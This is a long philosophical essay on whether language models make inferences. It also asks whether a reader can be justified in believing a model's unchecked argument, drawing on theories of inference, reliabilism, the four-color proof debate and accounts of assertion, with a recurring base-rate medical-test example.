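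In Siegel's counterexample, an adult customer waiting at the post office watches the clerk deal with someone else and is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, her facial expressions and the way she handles the packages, but could not say so if asked. The judgment still depends on those cues, and the better they indicate kindness, the better the judgment is. Siegel considers whether the customer might at least take it that *some* features or other support the judgment. That vague thought can't be what produces the judgment, because the particular features do. Perhaps the customer unconsciously takes those particular features to support it, but Siegel finds it hard to say what this would add to the fact that the customer responds to them.

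Taking the premises to support the conclusion is not enough for inference either. Smithies imagines that the depressed man mistakenly takes his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and that these thoughts then cause him, by mere association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. That is not an inference. So he also makes no inference if the same thoughts cause him, by mere association, to believe that the world is full of suffering, even though he takes his premise to support that conclusion. The taking has to lead to the conclusion in the right way, and Boghossian admits that the condition doesn't specify what that way is.

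In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) find that the other facts the condition was supposed to explain can each be explained at least as well without it. Whatever prevents people from seeing directly that the axioms of arithmetic support Fermat's last theorem could also prevent them from inferring the theorem directly from the axioms. The remark about the horoscope is odd because the speaker is being irrational by his own standards, whether or not he also holds contradictory beliefs.

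They keep a weaker condition. Someone who infers is committed to her premises supporting her conclusion, even if she has never thought about whether they do, because her inference is defensible only if they do. This seems right to me in the patient's case, because once he thinks of the town where nobody has the disease, he can't reasonably keep the 90% conclusion on the old grounds.

Wright's replacement is the Simple Proposal. A thinker infers *q* from some premises when she accepts the premises, moves to accept *q*, and does so for the reason that she accepts the premises. Wright compares this with ordinary action. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge heads for the kitchen. Her desire and her belief are her reasons, and she doesn't also need to think they are good ones. She does have to act on her desires and beliefs most of the time, since otherwise nobody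 would have grounds for saying she had them. Wright thinks the rules of inference work similarly. A thinker doesn't consult them, but something that didn't broadly conform to them wouldn't count as having beliefs.

Wright admits that this account is incomplete. Some people regularly reason from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *p*" to "not *q*", which is invalid. Conforming to a bad pattern can hardly be part of what it is to have beliefs, so something else must make these steps inferences, and Wright doesn't know what. The 90% mistake raises the same problem, because many people make it in the same way.

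Siegel treats inference as a distinctive way of responding to information. Instead of trying to define it, she contrasts it with other ways one thought can lead to another. Someone might think "sixteen people fit in this room" and then "sixteen days till the next full moon" because of the rhythm. The concept of salt might call up the concept of pepper, whatever the person was thinking about salt. A person might also respond to a thought by continuing a story, and a continuation that works well as fiction can be a poor inference.

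The contrast with storytelling is the hardest to apply to a language model. If a paragraph begins with a test's detection rate and a worried patient, "so you have a 90% chance of being ill" is a natural next sentence. The model may have produced it in response to the premise about the test, or because paragraphs of this sort tend to continue that way. Siegel's contrast explains the difference between these two cases but doesn't provide a way to tell which one occurred.

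### Rules built into a system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, define inference without mentioning responsibility or justification. They want a description that psychologists could use, including for thoughts that come quickly and unconsciously. In their account, the transition from one mental state to another is what they call a bare inferential transition if it meets three conditions:

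1. Both states have parts arranged in a structure, as the words of a sentence are. A picture doesn't qualify, because people can cut it up anywhere and each piece still shows part of the scene.
2. The system has a built-in rule of the form "if a state like this occurs, a state like that follows". The two states fit the rule because of their structure, whatever they are about, although the meanings of logical words such as "if" and "not" count.
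3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the transition.

Their example is someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow and then thinks that Bertha is a cow. The rule is that anything described by an adjective and a noun is also described by the noun alone, and it applies equally to a red bus. A rule is built in if the system moves from the first state to the second whenever the first occurs, barring malfunctions and similar interference. The rule doesn't have to be a thought or a stored sentence. This avoids Carroll's regress because the rule is never a premise.

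Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that people have such rules. Participants read a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed *p* for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made *q* come to mind more readily, but flashing *q* did not have the same effect on *p*. A simple association would normally work in both directions, whereas the logical rule works in only one.

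Inferences and associations also change in different ways. A person who learns that bananas are really red, and that she was the victim of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring "this is yellow" from "this is a banana". Such information doesn't undo an association, which weakens through extinction, when one thing repeatedly appears without the other, or through counterconditioning, when one of them is paired with something of the opposite value, such as a shock instead of a reward.

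The three conditions don't require the rule to be a good one. The 90% mistake could come from a built-in rule that the chance of B given A equals the chance of A given B. A system with that rule would be inferring every time it applied it, and would usually be wrong. Another system might write the same sentence only because "detects 90% of cases" and "a 90% chance" often occur together, in which case it would be associating. Changing the subject matter could help distinguish the two. If a model makes the same mistake about invented diseases, smoke alarms and a detection rate of 37%, a general rule becomes more plausible.

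Such a test would not be conclusive. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a system can have a rule but seldom follow it because other things interfere. They count a misinference as this kind of error, like that of a person who knows English but can't produce a sentence after brain damage. So behavior alone may not reveal the rule, and researchers would also have to look inside the model.

They also leave room for something like taking the premises to support the conclusion. In a rich inferential transition, the person is disposed to endorse the step by thinking "*p*, therefore *q*". A logician who rejects modus ponens might still make bare transitions by that rule without endorsing them. A model readily prints "therefore", but the word would show a rich transition only if it expressed a thought the model was disposed to have.

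### Inference as a judgment of similarity

The philosopher Cameron Buckner rejects a sharp line between association and inference. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes his 2019 account using his example of a population of lions. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick is dangerous, but these lions had learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness who sees one there judges the scene to be the same type as earlier ones and attacks. In Buckner's view, this judgment of similarity is an inference of the simplest kind. The lioness follows no logical rule, but she doesn't react mechanically either, since a giraffe means danger to her in one setting and food in another.

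Gottlieb and colleagues also describe a night when a storm leaves slightly too little sand to trap the giraffe's legs. The lioness can't see the difference, so she attacks and gets kicked in the head. She still made an inference, though a bad one.

This account is the most favorable to language models. A model that treats the patient's question as similar to questions that a detection rate does answer has made an inference in Buckner's sense, though a bad one. But it must also show the lioness's flexibility. If someone adds that nobody in the patient's town has ever had the disease, the same 90% should lead the model to a different conclusion. A model that still announced a 90% chance would look more like a frog that keeps snapping at pellets.

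### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

All these accounts apply to thinkers, and some philosophers deny that a language model is one. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, offer a short argument from rationality:

- R1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
- R2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
- Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The argument that ChatGPT does not think is valid, because its premises imply that a thinking ChatGPT would be both rational and not rational. A thinker is "rational" in this argument if its inferences are mostly correct, and an inference is correct if its starting belief entails or confirms its concluding belief.

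According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the case for R2 is that ChatGPT's beliefs, if it had any, would be about patterns among tokens. A belief that the word "Paris" often comes near the word "France" doesn't confirm that Paris is in France. ChatGPT would therefore constantly confuse words with the things they stand for. Stoljar and Zhang concede that its conclusions might also be about words. Its inferences might then be correct, but it would still be thinking only about tokens.

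R1 allows for ordinary human error. Stoljar and Zhang support it by imagining a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. They think it would be better to say that this thing doesn't think than that it thinks and is so extremely irrational.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject R1 with an argument of their own:

- I1. If something is being irrational, it is making incorrect inferences.
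- I2. If it is making incorrect inferences, it is making inferences.
- I3. If it is making inferences, it is thinking.
- Therefore, if something is being irrational, it is thinking.

Most of their defense concerns I2. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't decide that the student made no inference. The main theories also count bad inferences as inferences. On Boghossian's account, a person can wrongly take premises to support a conclusion. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, a system can have a bad rule, and on Buckner's, the lioness can misjudge the riverbed.

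They are surely right about single inferences, so the patient's argument can be mistaken and still be an inference. But this doesn't refute R1. Stoljar and Zhang were asking about something that *never* gets an inference right, and calling such a thing irrational in the sense of I1 already assumes that it infers. Wright's comparison with action gives their view some support, since a woman who hardly ever acted on her supposed desires would give nobody a reason to think she had them.

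R2 looks weaker to me. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the community around the proof checker Lean certified it in November 2026 after several independent checks. Its steps are therefore correct by any ordinary standard, so a defender of R2 must rely entirely on the claim that a model's beliefs could only be about tokens. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent the world the words describe, although this is controversial and they don't try to settle it.

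### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues don't conclude that models infer. They think that if models think at all, they probably only associate. Their argument has two premises. A transition is probably associative if the only direct ways to change it are extinction and counterconditioning, and not the giving of reasons. And those are the only direct ways to change a model's transitions. To defend the second claim, they go through four ways of changing what a model does:

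- **More training on text.** Suppose a model has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". Training on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely meet, breaks the habit. This is extinction.
- **Training on people's ratings.** A model that tells users "that's a stupid question" gets low scores until it stops. This is counterconditioning.
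- **Changing settings.** Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, alters the output without being directed at any particular transition. It resembles putting electrodes in someone's brain, which could disrupt inferences and associations alike.
- **Chatting.** A user can tell the model something that counts against what it wrote, and the model may then change its answer.

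Conversation is the difficult case. If a user points out that only 1% of people have the disease and the model withdraws its 90% claim, the model seems to have responded to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a fact can be a thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which a conversation doesn't change. So the model can't come to believe the 1% figure, and the figure can't be its reason for changing its answer. They also consider whether the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token affects the others, might respond to reasons. They answer that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, and whether an inference controls the model's attention is the point in dispute.

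The argument about weights seems too strong. A person with severe amnesia may keep no lasting memory of what her doctor tells her, but she can follow the explanation and change her mind before she forgets it. People also infer from suppositions they never believe, as when they assume something to show that it leads to a contradiction. Wright widens his definition of inference for this reason, so that accepting something within a supposition is enough. If temporary acceptance is enough for people, it is unclear why a model would need a lasting belief. The patterns of activity inside the network change as it processes the user's message, and they might serve as temporary acceptance.

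The comparison with conditioning is also weaker than it looks, because training might install a general rule that only more training could remove. The small network that Millière and Buckner describe learned from ordinary training to trace values through any chain of variables, which looks more like following a rule than like association. Gottlieb and colleagues cite contrary evidence that networks of this type don't bind values to variables, though their argument doesn't depend on it. Neither finding settles what the largest current models do.

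Floridi and colleagues reached a similar verdict in December 2025 by examining abduction, which is inference from some facts to a hypothesis that would explain them. They concluded that models only appear to do it. They think a model's explanations look like abduction because the people who wrote its training text were using abduction. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, holds that models do infer, but only to a limited extent. He credits the abstract and economical way language encodes information, which he thinks makes inference manageable across many subjects.

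Both sides' arguments are incomplete. A model's habits come from human text, but that doesn't show what the trained model now does with a premise. Gottlieb and colleagues warn that success at tasks that call for inference isn't decisive either. Part of a system might make inferences without the system as a whole doing so. Seeing, for example, depends on a great deal of processing that psychologists call inference, but a person who sees a chair hasn't inferred that it is there.

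### What the accounts imply for an argument nobody reviewed

Whether someone reading a model's argument makes an inference is a separate question from whether the model did. Wright raises the case of someone who accepts some premises, takes another person's word that they support a conclusion, and accepts the conclusion on that basis. He wonders whether this is inference, since the person hasn't carried out the step. Boghossian holds that people can't acquire the most basic takings by testimony and have to see the support for themselves. A reader who accepts that a model's premises support its conclusion because the model wrote "so" is in the position Wright describes.

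None of these accounts requires later review for something to count as an inference, so a model's argument could record an inference even if nobody ever checks it. The accounts disagree about what must have happened while the model was writing.

| Account | What makes a step an inference | An argument that a model wrote once and nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason | Not an inference in the sense that interests him, because people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning |
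| Commitment without taking (McHugh and Way) | They give no full account, but whoever infers is committed to the premises supporting the conclusion | Undecided. The absence of taking would not rule out an inference |
| Simple Proposal (Wright) | The thinker accepts the conclusion for the reason that she accepts the premises | An inference if the model accepted the premises and they were its actual reasons |
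| Distinctive response (Siegel) | The conclusion is an inferential response to information in the premises | An inference if the model responded in that way to what the premises said, and not just to the wording or to how such passages usually continue |
| Built-in rules (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | A built-in rule leads from one structured state to another because of their structure | An inference if such a rule produced the step, even a bad rule |
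| Similarity (Buckner, as Gottlieb and colleagues describe him) | The thinker flexibly judges that a case is of a familiar type | An inference if the model sorted the case in this way, even wrongly |
| Argument from rationality (Stoljar and Zhang) | A belief leads to another belief, correctly if the first entails or confirms the second | Not an inference if ChatGPT is typical, because it doesn't think |
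| Association only (Gottlieb and colleagues) | The transition responds to reasons, and not only to extinction or counterconditioning | Probably an association, if the model thinks at all |
| Appearance of abduction (Floridi and colleagues) | The thinker forms explanations and also validates them | It only looks like abduction |
| Inference through language (Rothschild) | Language encodes information in a form that makes inference manageable | It can be an inference |

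## Deciding whether an unchecked argument can justify a belief

A reader who hasn't settled whether a model inferred anything must still decide whether to believe what it wrote. The argument may make its conclusion more reasonable to believe than if the same model had merely asserted it, or it may add nothing. This depends partly on what justifies beliefs in general. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it was formed in a way that usually leads to the truth. Others hold that the believer must also have some grasp of why it is likely to be true. A belief based on an unchecked argument may meet the first standard without meeting the second.

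### Beliefs from reliable processes

Goldman (1979) argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one of his examples, a man named Humperdink studies logic with Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any statement made up of at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink comes to believe one such statement by applying this rule. One of the alternatives is "I exist", so the statement must be true whenever he believes it, but he doesn't notice this. His belief can't be wrong, but it is unjustified because he used a worthless rule to reach it.

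Goldman then looks for what distinguishes good causes of belief from bad ones. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalization often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposes that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view known as reliabilism. A reliable process can sometimes go wrong, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman doesn't specify exactly how reliable the process must be. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance.

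A belief can be justified even if the believer can't defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) includes Goldman's example of Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in a newspaper's science section. She still believes in them but has forgotten where she read about them. Her belief is justified because of how she acquired it. If she had read the same story in an untrustworthy publication, her belief would be unjustified, or much less justified, even if she couldn't tell the difference now.

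Reasoning needs a slightly different standard, because even perfect reasoning can lead to a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. In his theory, an inference justifies a belief if the inference process is at least conditionally reliable and the starting beliefs are justified.

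The mistaken inference about the medical test fails this standard. A patient may have excellent evidence that the test detects 90% of cases, but treating a test's detection rate as the chance that someone who tests positive is ill often leads from a true premise to a false conclusion. Working out how many sick and healthy people in 1,000 would test positive is conditionally reliable. Goldman's rule doesn't require anyone to review the inference afterwards, so a shopper who adds up three prices in her head and never checks the total can be justified in believing it.

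So an unchecked inference can justify a belief, but the shopper made the inference herself. Someone reading a model's argument relies partly on work done elsewhere. Goldman, with some hesitation, counts only processes inside the believer's nervous system. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg challenges this restriction with a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An informant forms a belief in a way that falls just short of justifying it, then passes it on to a listener who processes what she hears perfectly well. Goldberg thinks the listener's belief is also unjustified, so the source's reliability must matter too. His view is plausible for someone who takes the 1% prevalence figure from a model, since careful arithmetic can't make up for an invented number.

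Long arguments raise another difficulty, which Goldman admits in a note. A series of processes can be very unreliable even if each one is quite reliable. Suppose every premise and step of an argument has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chances that 10 or 20 of them are all right are

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Goldman's rule would still count the final belief as justified, because each link passes the test separately. He replies that he was describing people's ordinary idea of justification, which developed without anyone noticing this problem, and that a more ambitious theory might need stricter rules. A reader of long machine-written arguments needs those stricter rules.

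### The clairvoyant

The best-known objection to reliabilism comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man named Norman with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day the power gives him the belief that the President is in New York City, without any vision of the President there. BonJour thinks Norman's belief isn't justified, but reliabilism seems to imply that it is.

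Someone who believes whatever a model writes, with no idea how often it is right, is in much the same position. If the model happens to be very reliable, the simple version of reliabilism counts all the resulting beliefs as justified.

Reliabilists have replied in several ways:

- **Approved lists.** Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge particular beliefs by those lists. Norman's power resembles extrasensory perception, which many people distrust, so they judge his belief unjustified even when told that the power works.
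- **Primal systems.** Jack Lyons holds that a belief the person didn't infer is justified only if it comes from a system like vision, which develops through a mixture of learning and innate constraints. Norman's power sounds more like the result of radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank.
- **Defeat.** Norman's belief might start out justified but lose that status because of other things he knows or could work out.
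- **Evidence.** Juan Comesaña requires the believer to have evidence and to base the belief on it, and requires that forming such a belief on such evidence be reliable. Norman has no evidence at all.

Other philosophers reject the objection itself. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what makes a believer rational and responsible. Wallis argues in *Internalism and Irrationality* that such examples wrongly assume people can easily separate a person's point of view from that person's psychological processes.

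Approved lists explain why people disagree about trusting chatbots, since their lists differ, but they give a reader no way to decide whose list to use. Comesaña's reply is more useful because a reader can act on it. She can find out how well a model has done on questions like hers and base her belief on that. She then has a reason that Norman lacks, even if she doesn't understand the model's argument.

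### Seeing why the conclusion follows

Some philosophers ask for more than evidence that the source is reliable. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) cites John Locke, who defined knowledge as perceiving how ideas agree or disagree with each other. By that definition, nobody can know something just because someone else said it. The listener may hold a true belief, but she hasn't perceived how the ideas connect.

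The philosopher Tyler Burge has a more forgiving view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he holds that an inference justifies a belief when the premises support the conclusion and the believer understands why the step preserves truth, or at least tends to. But people can also have what he calls an entitlement, a right to rely on a source of belief without having reasons to. A child is entitled to believe what she sees, although she couldn't explain why eyesight is trustworthy. Burge extends this to memory, reasoning and other people's word. An entitlement requires a reliable ability, but he doesn't think reliability is enough.

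A reader gains more from following a valid argument than from taking someone's word for its conclusion. Suppose two patients correctly believe that a positive result means about a 9% chance of disease. One accepted the model's figure, while the other followed the calculation and saw that only about 9 of every 98 positive results come from people who have the disease.

A doctor now tells them that 10% of the people who come to this clinic have the disease. The patient who followed the calculation can redo it. Of 1,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, as do 81 of the 900 healthy people. Her chance of having the disease is 90 out of 171, or about 53%. The other patient doesn't know whether the doctor's remark matters, and has to ask the model again.

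The patient who followed the calculation also no longer depends on the model for the arithmetic. If she learned that the model's answers were wrong half the time, she would have no new reason to doubt the calculation, though she would have reason to doubt any figures she took from the model. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) similarly argues that ignoring who is speaking makes sense when people can inspect a claim directly, but that the speaker's identity is evidence when they can't. A single argument can contain both kinds of claim. The patient can check the division of 9 by 98 but probably can't check the prevalence of the disease.

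Requiring this kind of grasp for every justified belief would be too strict, because it would rule out most of what people learn from doctors, engineers and encyclopedias. But the requirement is hard to avoid when someone claims to believe a conclusion *because of* an argument. If she can't see how the premises support the conclusion, she is relying on the writer's word, however many steps the argument has.

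### The dispute over computer proof

Philosophers argued about a similar case decades before language models existed. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of cases and having a computer work through them. This took more than 1,000 hours of computing time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

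In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked what reason anyone had to believe the four-color theorem. Duede and Davey reconstruct his answer in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Since no person could go through all the steps of the proof, belief in the theorem rested on an extra premise, that carefully written computer programs reliably produce true claims. People can learn that this premise is true only from experience, because it is about a piece of equipment. Tymoczko accepted that mathematicians knew the theorem, but he thought they knew it the way scientists know the result of an experiment, whereas earlier theorems had seemed to be known by reasoning alone, which philosophers call a priori knowledge.

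Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician may remember that she has already proved a lemma and carry on. She doesn't first test her memory, and "my memory is reliable" isn't one of the premises of her proof. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers. Burge calls memory a rational resource, one that people may rely on in reasoning unless they have grounds for doubt. Reading a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning.

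Burge put Appel and Haken's computer in the same class as memory. The computer went through the cases much as they would have by hand, only faster, and they understood its procedure well enough to say in principle what it was doing at any moment. They were therefore entitled to accept its output without a premise about the reliability of computers. They would have lost this entitlement if they had discovered a malfunction.

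Burge later gave up a related claim, that people could have purely a priori grounds for believing what someone tells them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to regard this as a large mistake, because a listener first has to perceive the words. People have to see a printout too, so Tymoczko may have been right that some experience is involved. This concession doesn't undermine Burge's idea of entitlement, since a mathematician may still be entitled to trust her eyes without first testing them.

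The defense of Appel and Haken doesn't extend to a language model. Duede and Davey accept Burge's account of the four-color proof but point out that it depends on people understanding the program's procedure. Nobody can say in the same way what procedure a trained network follows. A language model is more like another of Burge's examples, a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. If the genius has a good enough record, people have reason to believe the results, but Duede and Davey deny that this gives them mathematical knowledge.

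An argument may add little to the reasons for believing its conclusion. In the example of the genius, the explanations may be correct, but people who can't follow them believe the theorems because of the genius's track record. They would have just as much reason to believe the theorems if the genius gave no explanations.

Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can check the model's proof herself or run a proof checker whose workings people understand. The second option suits proofs that are too long to read, as a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be. Without either check, a reader's trust rests on evidence about how often the machine is right, so Tymoczko's description fits language models better than it fitted Appel and Haken's program.

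Mathematicians sometimes trust people in this way too. The blog post *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) is by a computer scientist who tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof is correct but has no first-hand knowledge of it. The writer knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and admires Haken for modestly giving earlier mathematicians most of the credit. "Someone like that deserves to be right," the writer adds. The writer also mentions that a number of details in the proof were wrong and had to be fixed, but the writer's confidence in the theorem never depended on those details.

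### Right answers with unsound arguments

A model's answers and its arguments can differ in how often they are right. Suppose a model writes an argument and an answer for each of 100 questions, and experts find that 95 of the answers are right but only 60 of the arguments are sound. Such a gap could easily arise when training rewards only final answers. The ten-part argument described above, for example, would be sound only about 60% of the time.

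A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so all 60 sound arguments must support right answers, and this determines the rest of the table.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Unsound argument | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Now the model answers a new question of the same kind. A reader who knows its record on answers can be 95% confident before reading a word of the argument. Another reader knows only that 60% of the model's arguments are sound, and can't tell whether this one is. If the argument is sound, the conclusion is true. If it is unsound, the conclusion may be true anyway. The chance that the conclusion is true is therefore

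$$P(\text{true}) = 0.60 + 0.40 \times P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsound})$$

From the argument alone, she can count only on the 60% of cases in which such arguments are sound. Unsound arguments also reach the right answer 35 times out of 40, which brings the total to 95%, but she could learn that only from the model's record on answers. Without the record, she might guess that unsound arguments are right half the time on a yes-or-no question, for a total of 80%. The record therefore gives her a better reason to accept the conclusion than the unchecked argument does.

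Someone who has both the record and the argument is no worse off for having the argument, provided she believes the conclusion for the right reason. Suppose she knows the record but doesn't think of it, and is persuaded by a faulty argument instead. In Goldman's terms she was justified *ex ante*, because she could have reached the same belief reliably from what she already knew. But she based her belief on a bad argument, so it isn't justified. She is like Turri's juror, who has heard good evidence of the defendant's guilt but convicts him because he looks suspicious.

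A one-line answer from a model that is right 95% of the time deserves more confidence than two pages of unchecked argument from a model that is right 70% of the time on the same questions. The second reply's length and care don't change this unless the reader can tell that its reasoning is good. It is therefore a mistake to rank bare assertions lowest, unchecked arguments above them and checked arguments highest.

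Loi recommends judging an argument separately from its source, and found that AI systems often mix the two judgments. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.359 out of 1 when Loi attributed it to the antiwar group CODEPINK, and at 0.639 when he attributed the same text to the College Republicans. Some of the models' written assessments suggest that doubts about whether a group would say such a thing lowered the argument's score. A reader can make the opposite mistake by taking a model's good record as a sign that this particular argument is sound, which in the example would be wrong 40% of the time.

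### Whose record, and on what

The 95% figure is useful only if it describes questions like the reader's. Reliabilists call the difficulty of choosing the relevant class the generality problem. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. We could call his process perception, vision, or seeing a maple on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different success rate. Reliabilists have proposed several ways to choose, including appeals to psychology and to how ordinary people would describe the process, but none has settled the dispute.

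A model's overall record can hide large differences in its accuracy on different kinds of question. Suppose the model answers 1,000 medical questions, of which 900 are routine and 100 concern rare diseases. It gets 890 of the routine questions and 60 of the rare-disease questions right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but a patient with a rare disease should expect it to be right only 60% of the time. If she can follow its argument and has good evidence for the premises, the argument may give her a much better reason to believe the answer than the model's record does.

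Records also go out of date. The philosopher Matthew Frise notes that weather forecasts are more reliable today than they were twenty years ago, and asks which period counts when people judge a belief based on a forecast. Companies replace their models far more often than every twenty years, so a record may describe a model the reader no longer uses.

The reader also needs to find out which answers were right without relying on the model. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, even though her procedure could never have produced evidence against it. Someone who asks a model 100 questions, accepts every answer and then credits it with 100 right answers makes the same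 mistake.

### Places where an argument can be tested

Popper's view of criticism suggests that an unchecked argument offers definite points to test, which a bare claim with the same record does not. For example, in the nineteenth century the barrister Alfred Kempe published an argument for the four-color theorem that turned out to be wrong. But Wilson explains that later mathematicians, including Appel and Haken in their successful proof, reused important ideas from it. One of these ideas was a way of using Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of countries, borders and meeting points on a map.

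Kempe's conclusion was true but his argument was unsound, like 35 of the 100 answers in the example. Because he wrote out his steps, other mathematicians could find which ones failed and keep the rest. If he had only announced that four colors were enough, he would still have been right, but nobody could have built on his work. The failure of his proof also didn't show that the theorem was false.

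Until somebody does test an argument, though, it supports its conclusion no better than the reader's reasons for trusting its premises and steps allow.

An argument can even leave its reader with less excuse for believing it. Goldman discusses a man named Jones whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are not real. Jones has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman thinks these beliefs are unjustified because Jones would have given them up if he had used his evidence properly. So a belief from a reliable process can be unjustified if the believer could and should have used another reliable process that would have led her to drop it. Goldman has in mind recalling what one already knows and working out what it implies, and he doesn't require people to look for new evidence.

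Suppose a nurse knows that a disease is rare and that healthy people often test positive for it. She reads a model's argument that a 90% detection rate means a 90% chance of illness, and accepts it because the model is usually right. A moment's thought about what she already knew would have exposed the bad step, so by Goldman's standard her belief is unjustified, whatever the model's record. A patient who accepts the same argument, but would have to look up the prevalence and the false-positive rate, hasn't failed in the same way. If the nurse had read only the model's conclusion that the patient was probably ill, she could still have worked out the chance herself, but she would have had no faulty step to catch.

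## Deciding whether the text is an assertion at all

Calling a model's argument a mere assertion assumes that somebody is asserting it. A doctor who tells a patient "A positive result means you have a 90% chance of having the disease" is asserting something, but many philosophers think that nobody asserts that sentence when a chatbot prints it. If they are right, the chatbot's sentence doesn't qualify even as a mere assertion, because every assertion has a person who must answer for it.

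### What a speaker takes on

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains assertion by what it commits a speaker to. Someone who asserts a claim takes responsibility for giving reasons for it if challenged, and licenses listeners to repeat it. If the patient repeats the 90% to a relative who asks how anyone could know that, the patient can refer the relative to the doctor. A doctor with no good answer should withdraw the claim.

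Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* builds on Brandom and stresses that speakers owe these things to particular people. If the 90% turns out to be wrong, the doctor owes this patient an apology or an excuse. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* describes the speaker's commitment to the truth of a statement as an obligation to ensure that it is true. A sincere doctor who never looked up how common the disease is has not met that obligation. Löhr adds that an assertion nobody challenges becomes part of what both sides take for granted, so the doctor and patient would discuss treatment on the assumption that the 90% is correct.

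A listener benefits from all this even without hearing any reasons. The listener knows whom to ask, and the doctor has a motive to check before speaking, because patients and colleagues will trust the doctor less after enough false claims.

If a chatbot can't assert anything, it also can't give an argument in the sense of a speech act, because that requires the speaker to assert the premises. It can still produce an argument in the sense of a set of statements, which a reader can examine regardless of who or what wrote them.

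### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an AI system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that their purpose is to inform people how things are, and the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it.

A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the requirement of a descriptive function. If the 90% sentence is a likely continuation, the model does its job by printing it. Butlin and Viebahn think models may acquire a descriptive function when developers fine-tune them for correctness, or for groundedness, which means keeping to what their sources support. Their case looks stronger now that developers reward models directly for correct answers, at least on questions whose answers a program can check.

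Sanctions are a bigger obstacle. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that Butlin and Viebahn's requirement has three parts:

1. Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may meet the condition of sensitivity, because users can track how often a chatbot is right, and training on people's ratings shapes a model's later behavior according to how credible those people found its answers. But they see little reason to think that anything is bad *for* a chatbot. They suggest that having interests would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

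They defend the condition with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their tracking, yet it seems absurd to say the thermometer asserts that it is 20 degrees outside.

By this account, a fine-tuned chatbot that prints the 90% sentence has wrongly described the patient's chances without asserting anything. The patient can click the thumbs-down button or cancel a subscription, which may hurt the company, but the chatbot cannot lose anything. The requirement concerns what a speaker is capable of, so a doctor who makes the same claim and faces no consequences has still made an assertion.

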